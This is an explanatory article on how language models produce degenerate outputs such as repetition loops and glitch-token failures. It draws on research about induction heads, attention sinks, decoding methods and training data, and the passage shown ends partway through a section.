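# What degenerate outputs reveal about the mechanisms of language models

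## How a language model writes, and what counts as a degenerate output

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Given some text, the network computes the probability of each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write this way, and their output usually reads like ordinary prose. Sometimes the output breaks down, and these breakdowns fall into a few recognisable kinds.

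A verbatim loop is output that repeats the same token sequence repeatedly. Google's Gemini produced a well-publicised one in the summer of 2025. While working on a coding bug, it wrote a long series of self-reproaches, each naming something larger that it had disgraced. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer reported. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" in a post that Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reproduced.

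Asking for repetition can fail too. Researchers who told ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat the word "poem" forever got a long run of "poem" and then unrelated text. In the same year, people who asked OpenAI's models to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" got back the word "distribute". The string, a Reddit username, was a glitch token, meaning that it was in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in training. Models that read their own output can drift. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the conversations tended to move from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to emoji or near-empty messages. Models can also fail to recall facts from a very long input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how a model asked about a sentence it received half a million words earlier often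 gives an answer that is vague, wrong or pieced together from the last few pages.

A degenerate output is one whose form breaks down. A reader can usually spot it from the prompt and the reply alone, without knowing anything about the subject. A fluent error, such as the wrong year for a battle in a well-formed sentence, is noticeable only to someone who checks the history. A fact lost from the input is a borderline case, because the reply may still read well and a reader can find the loss only by comparing the reply with the input.

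It can also be unclear where a single failure begins. Before Gemini's escalating list became a verbatim loop, it was already close to a semantic loop, which is output that keeps returning to the same content in different words. The onset, or first token of the failure, could reasonably be either the first "disgrace" or the first exact repeat.

### From text to probabilities

Most language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". We can follow its last token, "cat", through the layers.

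A table inside the model first converts "cat" into its embedding, a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part, known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

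$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The value $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at one position after layer $\ell$. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, that state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore isolate one component's contribution, or remove it and observe the effect.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working side by side. Each head computes three shorter lists from the hidden state at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

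$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. If a head can see three positions with scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. If all three scores are equal, each position gets a third of the weight, however low the scores are, so a softmax head cannot assign zero weight to all of them.

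The MLP processes each position separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, passes it through a function that typically flattens negative values, and, when active, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, model this layer as a memory. In their model, a neuron's input weights detect a pattern, and its output weights store what the model learned in training about which tokens are likely to follow. But Barez and colleagues note that single neurons in real models often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A neuron that is active during a failure may therefore have other functions, which switching it off could disrupt.

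After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at "cat" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Picking a token, and measuring confidence

A program then chooses the next token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. To control how random the draw is, the program divides every logit by a temperature setting before the softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and lower ones sharpen it.

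Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Imagine a model with only three plausible continuations of "The cat sat on the":

| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "floor" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 |

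Three equally likely tokens would give the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits, and a certain choice would give zero. Low entropy means the model is confident, but an observer can't tell from entropy alone what it is confident about. For example, entropy is low halfway through a famous quotation because the quotation largely determines the next token.

After the program picks a token, it adds the token to the input, where the network processes it in the same way as text the user typed. Ordinary decoding does not remove tokens once they are picked, so a small error can affect the next prediction and the ones after it. How far the error spreads depends on how the network handles repeated text.

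### The induction circuit

Transformers contain attention heads, called induction heads, that continue repetitions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promotes the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic define it by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). They use random tokens so that the model can't predict the sequence using what it learned from ordinary text.

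Barez and colleagues illustrate the circuit with the sequence A B C A B, where the right continuation is C. An induction head cannot predict C alone, because the embedding of C contains no information about B having come before it. The prediction therefore takes two steps in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position holding C now also carries a mark meaning "preceded by B". The first B carries "preceded by A", and so on.
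2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B issues a query that matches the mark "preceded by B". The match is at C, so nearly all the head's attention goes there. The head copies C's identity into the current position, and the logit for C rises.

Induction heads need two steps, which explains why Olsson and colleagues found none in one-layer models. They then changed the design so that each key combined the current token with the previous one. This replaced the previous-token head without adding a second layer, and one-layer models then improved at using context too.

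This circuit is useful because it works whatever A and B are, so a model can handle a surname, a variable name or an invented word that it has met only once, a few lines earlier. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just when models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what the heads contribute by zeroing the output of every induction head in three models that were learning artificial token sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

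Copying can make a model's predictions worse even in ordinary text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" until "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once their induction heads had formed, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

The same circuit might produce a loop. Suppose the model above writes C. The sequence is now A B C A B C, so the circuit promotes A, then B, then C again, and each repetition adds another earlier match for the circuit to find. Normally, the other contributions to the logits prevent this. In a simplified two-layer transformer that Wang and Sato construct, a token's logit is the sum of a copying term and the logarithm of how often the token followed the current one in training. The logarithm is never positive, so it can only lower a token's logit. A continuation with a 10%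 training frequency loses about 2.3. For a loop to continue, the copying term would have to keep outweighing that penalty. This makes induction heads a plausible cause of loops, but Olsson and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they get stuck.

### The attention sink

The other mechanism that recurs in these failures comes from the softmax. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed that language models give surprisingly high attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They named these positions attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that both receives exceptionally high attention and carries little information, so a heavily attended token that matters to the answer is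 not a sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Meta's large open model Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the text.

Xiao and colleagues' explanation starts from the constraint that a head's attention weights must sum to one. Most heads have a narrow function that doesn't apply at most positions. If a head spread its attention evenly at those positions, it would still add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream. It interferes less if it puts the weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues show this in one head of Gemma 7B, a Google model. The head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends mainly to the opening marker, whose value vector is the smallest they measured in that head, so it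 adds almost nothing. The first position suits this role because every later token can attend to it. The meaning of the token there seems not to matter, since the model still attended heavily to the first four tokens when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position. A model can solve the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which lets weights be zero and doesn't rescale them to sum to one.

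That proof covers one task, so it doesn't show that every sink in a real model exists for this reason, and there is evidence that the causes vary. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that older OpenAI model to several components, but notes that each component is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Mamba, a family of models that carry a running state instead of using softmax attention. Ran-Milo had cited earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. The disagreement may be due to measurement, since Mamba has no attention weights and researchers must reconstruct an equivalent. If the newer finding holds up, the sum-to-one rule is still a good explanation of sinks in ordinary transformers, but sinks can also arise without it.

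Barbero and colleagues think sinks also help the whole network by limiting how much information mixes between positions. When they changed a single word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effects spread much further through Gemma 7B without the opening marker. Sinks thus have a function, and disturbing them can cause failures. Xiao and colleagues saw text prediction collapse when the first tokens dropped out of memory. In some models, researchers have traced the formation of sinks to a few MLP neurons.

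### Linking a mechanism to a failure

One of the two main tools researchers use to connect a component to a behaviour is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in hidden states, such as whether a loop is about to begin. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses it.

In ablation, researchers switch off a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average, and check what changes in the text. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of ablating the same number of random components, and testing unrelated abilities for side effects. If the text doesn't change, the component may still matter, because networks often have several routes to the same output and another component may have taken over.

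Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of each of their arguments, from correlational to causal, separately for small and large models. Their causal evidence came from small models, and they had no ablations for their largest models. A similar scale works for rating arguments about failures.

| Grade | What researchers have shown | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Co-occurrence | The mechanism is active when the failure happens | Both may result from something else |
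| 2. Prediction | The mechanism correctly predicts failures nobody had seen | A rival explanation may predict the same ones |
| 3. Ablation | Switching the component off changes the failure | The component may be one of several causes, or the damage may be general |
| 4. Repair | A fix aimed at the mechanism works on unseen cases and leaves other abilities intact | The fix may not carry over to other models |

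Co-occurrence is especially weak evidence of what causes a loop, because induction heads respond to repetition and will be active in any looping text, whether or not they started the loop. Prediction is a stricter test. If a glitch token misbehaves because training hardly touched its embedding, a search for other such embeddings should turn up new glitch tokens before anyone has typed them.

An ablation can provide evidence about the cause of a loop without being a usable repair. Switching off every induction head, for example, might well end a loop, but it would also remove much of the model's ability to learn from context. Many programs apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This can stop a loop without revealing what caused it.

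Even a successful change to the right mechanism can be hard to interpret. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each attention head a gate, a learned multiplier between zero and one on its output, so that a head could add nothing without needing a sink. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated models scored more than 10 points higher on a test of long inputs. But the models were trained with the gate, which also made training more stable and the attention layer more expressive, so the better scores can't be credited to the weaker sink alone.

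## Repetition loops after ordinary text

A language model can fall into a loop even when the prompt doesn't ask for repetition. It continues an ordinary passage sensibly for a sentence or two, then repeats the same sentence until the program stops it. Researchers have studied these loops for years, partly because they are easy to reproduce with a small model and greedy decoding.

### Why the most probable text repeats

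Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 760 million parameters, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They decoded with beam search, which at each step keeps the several candidate continuations with the highest total probability. With 32 candidates, the model named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over. When they instead drew tokens at random from the full distribution, the text stopped repeating but became incoherent, and the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

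A repetition loop can be far more probable under a model than a human passage of the same length, even though humans rarely write loops and training raises the probability of human text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In Holtzman and colleagues' plots, the token probabilities of human text jump up and down, while those of beam-search text stay high. If the tokens of a 200-token human passage have a typical probability of 0.3, the whole passage has a probability of about 10<sup>-105</sup>. A 200-token loop whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has a probability of about 13%. Any procedure that searches for the most probable passage will therefore tend to find loops, even if the model assigns sensible probabilities to normal text.

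That can't be the whole explanation, because greedy decoding also loops, and it never compares whole passages. Something must raise the probability of the repeated tokens as the text goes on. Consistent with this, Holtzman and colleagues found that when a phrase was repeated in the input, its probability rose with every repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including random ones.

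They proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, as a remedy. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. If "mat" has a probability of 0.70, "sofa" 0.20 and "floor" 0.10, a threshold of 0.9 removes "floor" and leaves "mat" at 0.78 and "sofa" at 0.22. The method amounts to greedy decoding when the threshold is near zero and to sampling from all tokens when it is one.

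### Each repeat makes the next more probable

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the feedback systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, in which only 0.02% of sentences are consecutive repeats. The model still looped under greedy decoding. Given a description of a lunar crater, it wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, and repeated that sentence until the output ended.

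To isolate the cause, they chose the text themselves. They took a sentence, pasted up to 100 copies of it one after another, fed the result to the model, and read off the probability of each token in each copy. In their example, the question is how probable "oranges" is after "I love oranges. I love", compared with "I love" alone. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average probability in the $n$-th repeat is

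$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_l \mid n \text{ earlier copies},\ x_1,\dots,x_{l-1})$$

One earlier copy was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability then rose almost continuously with more copies until it levelled off. A higher probability isn't enough to cause a loop, because greedy decoding still won't pick a token that goes from 0.1% to 1%. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of tokens that had both risen in probability and become the model's top choice, and that share rose too.

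Xu and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. The random strings are the most informative because the rise there must come from copying the context, as in Olsson and colleagues' tests for induction heads. But Xu and colleagues did not look inside the network and left the deeper reasons for the effect to future work.

Sentences that started out more probable gained probability faster as they were repeated, and reached high values after only a few copies. Greedy decoding therefore risks loops in two ways. It writes highly probable sentences, which are most prone to reinforce themselves. It also always picks the most probable token, which is increasingly the repeated one.

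If this feedback causes loops, weakening it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues continued training their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty for each token in each repeat:

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

The penalty vanishes when $P_n$, the token's probability in the $n$-th repeat, equals $\lambda P_{n-1}$. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the model learned to halve the probability each time. After this training, the probabilities in the pasted-copies test dropped rapidly instead of rising. In ordinary greedy output, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting human text. This is good causal evidence about the behaviour, though it doesn't identify which component of the model is responsible.

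Results from unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, complicate this. One version cut duplicate sentences further, to 0.05%, but Xu and colleagues found that models trained with this method still showed self-reinforcement. Evidently a model can have self-reinforcement and still rarely loop, presumably because it rarely writes the first repeat.

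### Why sampling can escape an early loop and not a late one

Suppose a model has started repeating a ten-token cycle and the program samples at temperature 1. If each expected token has probability $p$, the chance of drawing all ten and completing the next cycle is $p^{10}$.

| Probability of each token | Chance of one more cycle | Chance of ten more cycles | Average tokens before a departure | Entropy per step (bits) |
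|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 999 | 0.01 |

The entropy column assumes that one alternative token holds all the remaining probability. In the first row, where each token continues the loop with probability 0.9, the model will probably sample a different token and leave the loop before completing another cycle. In the last row, where the probability is 0.999, the loop will run for about a thousand tokens on average. Self-reinforcement can raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.999. Even after the model leaves the loop, the earlier copies are still in the context and can cause it to return.

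Nucleus sampling helps even less once a loop has started. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 fills the set by itself, so the program can draw nothing else. Even the loop in the first row becomes inescapable while its tokens stay at that level. Yet Xu and colleagues found that nucleus sampling with that threshold cut duplicate four-word sequences from 44.2% of the output to 1.4%, against 1.1% in human text. It probably does this by stopping most loops from forming. They suggest that randomly drawn sentences are less probable, and so reinforce themselves less, and that random draws interrupt copying before it builds up.

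Mild penalties fail late in a loop because the repeated token is by then too probable. A token with probability 0.9 leads its alternatives combined by 2.2 on the logit scale, and one with probability 0.999 leads by 6.9. If a program subtracts 3 from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and the alternatives are all new, the first token's probability drops to 0.31 but the second's only to 0.98. A penalty large enough to break a late loop would distort text that repeats words for good reasons. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a more selective rule called DRY, which several open-source programs for running models have adopted. It penalises a token only if that token would extend a sequence that already occurs in the context. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, so it increases as the loop gets stronger.

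### How often newer models loop

Loops after ordinary text have become less common since GPT-2. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) attributes the decline to larger models and better instruction data (the example requests and answers that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant). Several instruction-tuned models looped little in its tests. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, but their loops have different causes.

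The older kind of loop still occurs in recent models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports two forms of it in a group of models with up to 31 billion parameters. In a tight loop, most visible in the two largest models, the output gets stuck repeating a sequence. In a soft loop, the model keeps numbering new list entries, but the entries all become the same answer. A repetition penalty of 1.15 or more reduced the looping in several cases, but at 1.30 a stock refusal came out as "I cannot help with thus", because the penalty applied to "this", which the model had already used.

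Loop rates are hard to estimate. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, on a Chinese task with a very long input. The model repeated itself while reasoning in 2 of 10 samples, and in none of 3 when the researchers drew only 3. The two results are consistent, because a model that loops 20% of the time will produce three clean samples in a row about half the time. Two loops in ten samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Under a stricter criterion, which counted only loops and whole-sentence repetition, the rate was 4–6%. Much of the apparent difference between models may come from the choice of prompts and the definition of a loop.

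### The same looping text by two routes

Self-reinforcement describes what happens to the probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether all loops share a single mechanism. In 2025, researchers tested this by getting a model to produce the same looping text under two conditions and comparing the model's internal computations.

They used Pythia, a family of openly available models that share the same training data and differ in size. Their main experiments used the version with 1.4 billion parameters, and they repeated them on versions with 70 million and 6.9 billion. They defined a cycle as a token sequence that keeps recurring until the end of the output, so a sentence that the model repeats once before moving on doesn't count. They took about 16,000 sentences from a large text collection, cut each one off partway through, and let the model continue it with greedy decoding. About 82% of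 the continuations ended in a cycle, typically around 25 tokens long.

These continuations were the natural condition. For the other condition, the researchers built prompts that made copying the evident task, so that the context would lead the model to copy. Each of these prompts led to the same looping text as its natural counterpart, so differences inside the network between the two conditions could not come from the repeated words.

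Larger models are often said to loop less, but the results here support that only in part:

| Pythia model | Natural prompts ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 98.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 82.5% |
| 6.9 billion | 83.1% |

The smallest model stands out, and the other two are indistinguishable. The researchers used only 1,000 sentences for the smallest and largest models.

The first difference was in the model's confidence. In the natural condition, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability, with low entropy, from the early cycles onwards. In the copying condition, its confidence started low and rose markedly around the second cycle, as though it needed one complete example to establish the pattern. After several cycles, confidence was similarly high in both conditions. In larger models, probability rose more steeply and entropy fell faster.

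The researchers then scored each attention head by how far its output favoured the token that continued the repetition over alternatives. A positive score means that the head pushed towards the loop, and a negative score means that it pushed away. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads, L4H4 (head 4 of layer 4) and L9H9, contributed in both conditions. Others, such as L8H12 and L10H2, stood out in only one. In natural loops, many heads across the network contributed a little, and did so early. In the copying condition, a few heads accounted for most of the push towards the loop, while a growing number pushed away from it. It remains unclear what those opposing heads do, but they did not stop the loop.

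The contrast between the conditions was much weaker in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both. Their contribution jumped at the second cycle, when there was a pattern to copy. The largest model looked more like the middle one, but the researchers ran it at lower numerical precision to save memory and regard its head scores as less reliable.

As a last test, they replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling and varied the threshold. They recorded how many outputs still repeated and how closely the repeated text matched the greedy version. When the prompt contained few cycles, nearly all outputs still repeated at thresholds below 0.5, but often with different words from the greedy version. The match score, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.5 in the copying condition and below 0.25 in the natural one. With more cycles in the prompt, copying prompts led back to almost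 exactly the greedy text even at high thresholds, while natural prompts led to more varied text.

In one example with listings for film downloads, the copying prompt produced the same listing again at thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The natural prompt produced a similar listing at 0.2, a sentence about superhero films at 0.6, and an unrelated title with no repetition at 1.

It is less clear how far sampling reduced the number of natural loops. The researchers describe the effect as small in one place, and elsewhere report a lower rate of repetition for natural prompts than for copying prompts. They also used a looser criterion in this test, counting any output that repeated even once, so some of the persistent "loops" at higher thresholds may have been brief repeats from which the model recovered.

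The experiment suggests that identical looping text can have different causes. In the same model, the same words came with different confidence curves, attention heads and responses to sampling. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which of these patterns lies behind it.

The study measured what each head contributed but did not switch any heads off, so it does not establish that these heads cause the loops. On the scale introduced earlier, it is evidence of co-occurrence, and many of the heads active in natural loops may only be responding to the repetition. The design also guarantees some difference at the start, because a copying prompt gives the model a pattern to copy from the first token, whereas after a natural prompt the model has to write the first repeat itself. The convergence in later cycles is consistent with this, since the two contexts look alike once they contain enough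 copies. Researchers have since ablated some heads and neurons, which is a more direct test of whether they cause the loops.

### Whether a loop is a sign of uncertainty

None of this explains why a model writes the first repeat. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model falls back on simpler behaviour when it doesn't know how to continue. The most complex fallback is hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. Degenerate text, such as earlier statements in new wording, is simpler, and verbatim repetition is the simplest.

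Ivgi and colleagues deliberately created uncertainty with 95 questions, such as one asking for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model that follows the format has to make up the other twenty, repeat itself, or break off. The researchers labelled every item in the answers as correct, hallucinated or repeated. Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models mostly repeated items, and larger ones invented more. More training had the same effect. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, and later versions gave more correct answers but also more false ones. Instruction tuning generally shifted the balance in the same direction.

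The shift also appears in answers to questions about made-up people, such as a manga artist who doesn't exist. The share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition declined. Raising the temperature also reduced repetition, but it produced more false items and fewer correct ones. Adding randomness to stop a loop can therefore replace obvious repetition with errors that are harder to spot.

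Within a single answer, correct items usually came first, then hallucinations, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues compared this order with random orderings and found that chance could not explain it. But part of the order follows from the labels, because a model can't repeat an item before it has written one. Uncertainty also grows with length in this set-up. By the time the model has run out of colours, it has written a long and very regular list, and self-reinforcement would be strong in that context. The made-up subjects are better evidence for the role of uncertainty, because the model lacks the knowledge from the first item.

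This hypothesis appears to contradict the measurements inside loops. An uncertain model should show high entropy, but loops have low entropy. *LoopGuard* (2026), for instance, describes loops as a low-entropy state that sustains itself and is hard to leave.

Ivgi and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge, and they note that selecting a fallback may raise the logits of certain tokens and hide the uncertainty from the output. In the Olympic example, a model can lack any information about a sixth colour and still assign "Blue" a very high probability as the next word, because a repeated list requires it. Entropy measures only how concentrated the next-word probabilities are. Low entropy in the middle of a loop is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. It would appear whatever had started the loop, since Xu and colleagues produced rising confidence just by pasting in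 copies of text.

If a loop starts because the model lacks knowledge, entropy might rise just before the loop and then collapse as repetition takes over. The Pythia experiment comes close to testing this, but its result doesn't support the idea. Natural loops, which a fallback should explain, already showed high confidence in their early cycles. Confidence started low in the copying condition, where the prompt had set up the repetition. However, the curves cover only the cycles, so entropy may still have risen briefly before the first one.

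The Pythia researchers have changed their view of which loops are the fallback. An earlier version of their work linked natural loops to rich information from the context, and suggested that the model copies by default when such information is missing. The latest version reverses this and treats natural loops as the fallback, so summaries of the work can differ depending on which version they use. The latest version also reports that the heads behind prompted copying specialise gradually over training, whereas natural repetition appears early and has no well-defined circuit. In natural loops, attention goes disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, which the researchers take as a sign that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve relevant context.

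The newer reading fits Ivgi and colleagues' hypothesis better, but heavy attention to uninformative tokens is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. Attention sinks are uninformative too, and they receive most of the attention in normal text. Testing the hypothesis also requires a measure of uncertainty other than next-token probabilities, because otherwise no pattern of entropy could count against it. One such measure is whether the model can answer a question, with prompt length and format held fixed. If loops began just as often after questions it could answer as after questions it couldn't, uncertainty would not be what starts them.

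## Training data or trained network as the source of loops

Even if models repeat themselves when they run out of knowledge, there must be a reason they fall back on repetition. Researchers have attributed this tendency to the training text, which contains plenty of repetition, and to the trained network, especially its copying circuits. These explanations are compatible, since a network acquires its circuits from text. But if the text alone determined how models loop, different models trained on the same text should loop in much the same way.

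### Loops from the statistics of language

The data account can do without a neural network altogether. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, analysed a Markov model, which chooses each word by looking only at the one before it. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The diagonal entries of the matrix power $B^k$ then give the probability that a text now at a given word will be back there after $k$ steps. Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

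$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponent is $2k$ because a repetition goes round a loop of $k$ words twice. Under greedy decoding each word has only one possible successor, so $\zeta n$ is 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

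Fu and colleagues then derive upper limits on $R$, one of which rises with what they call inflow. A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities that each other word leads to it. Inflow differs from frequency, which gives more weight to common predecessors, so a word can have high inflow because thousands of rare words lead to it. They argue that high-inflow words, rather than frequent ones, make a text return to earlier words, and that language itself therefore causes loops.

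Their remedy merges pairs such as "involved in" into a single token when the first word strongly predicts the second. In a language model trained on Wikipedia, this cut the share of repeated word sequences from 19.5% with nucleus sampling to 15.6%. Human raters scored the two methods almost the same for repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38.

To extend the theory from Markov models to real language models, Fu and colleagues assume that the probabilities at each step differ from the Markov ones only by small random amounts that average out to zero. Self-reinforcement violates that assumption, because each repeat makes the same words more likely. Inflow might explain why a text returns to a word, but it can't explain why each repeat makes another more likely.

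### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether loops come from the training data. They scored texts by the share of two-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by this score, divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

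Repetitive documents may also differ from others in subject and style, so this correlation is not conclusive. Li and colleagues therefore trained on whole datasets but hid each repeated phrase from the attention layers with 60% probability. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to the earlier copy. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

| Training on Wikipedia text | Repeated two-word sequences in greedy output | Perplexity |
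|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |

The figure for human text is 3.6%. Hiding repeated phrases raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text. When people write about a subject, they reuse its names and terms, and a model without access to the earlier uses predicts those words less well.

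This is good causal evidence that models learn to loop from repetition. It is less clear evidence that loops come from the data rather than the network. Li and colleagues left the repetition in the text but blocked the model's access to the earlier copy, which induction heads use. Their method therefore interferes with the training of copying circuits as much as it changes the data.

They also tested whether inflow matters apart from repetition. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31% of the training words, lowered repetition from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive affected 8% of the words and lowered repetition almost as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. Most of the benefit of Fu and colleagues' method therefore seems to come from removing repetition.

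The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers. The share of repeated sequences fell from 47.8% to 15.1% with a dataset low in repetition, but rose to 54.1% with instruction data they built from Wikipedia. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that learning to follow instructions doesn't prevent loops by itself.

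### How text builds copying circuits

On the network account, copying circuits make a model tend to loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared natural and prompted loops in Pythia and found only partial overlap between the attention heads involved, so copying circuits are probably not the full explanation. The account also does not explain why a network has such circuits.

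In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics. They varied the frequency and reliability of repetition in the text. Frequency is the share of positions at which an earlier token appears again, as when "Harry" recurs after "Harry Potter". Reliability is how often the recurring token is followed by the same continuation as before, here "Potter".

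Both had to be high enough for induction heads to form, and reliability mattered more. When returning tokens made up 10% of the text, the heads formed once reliability reached 30%. At a reliability of 10% they never formed, however often tokens returned. The fitted boundary is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

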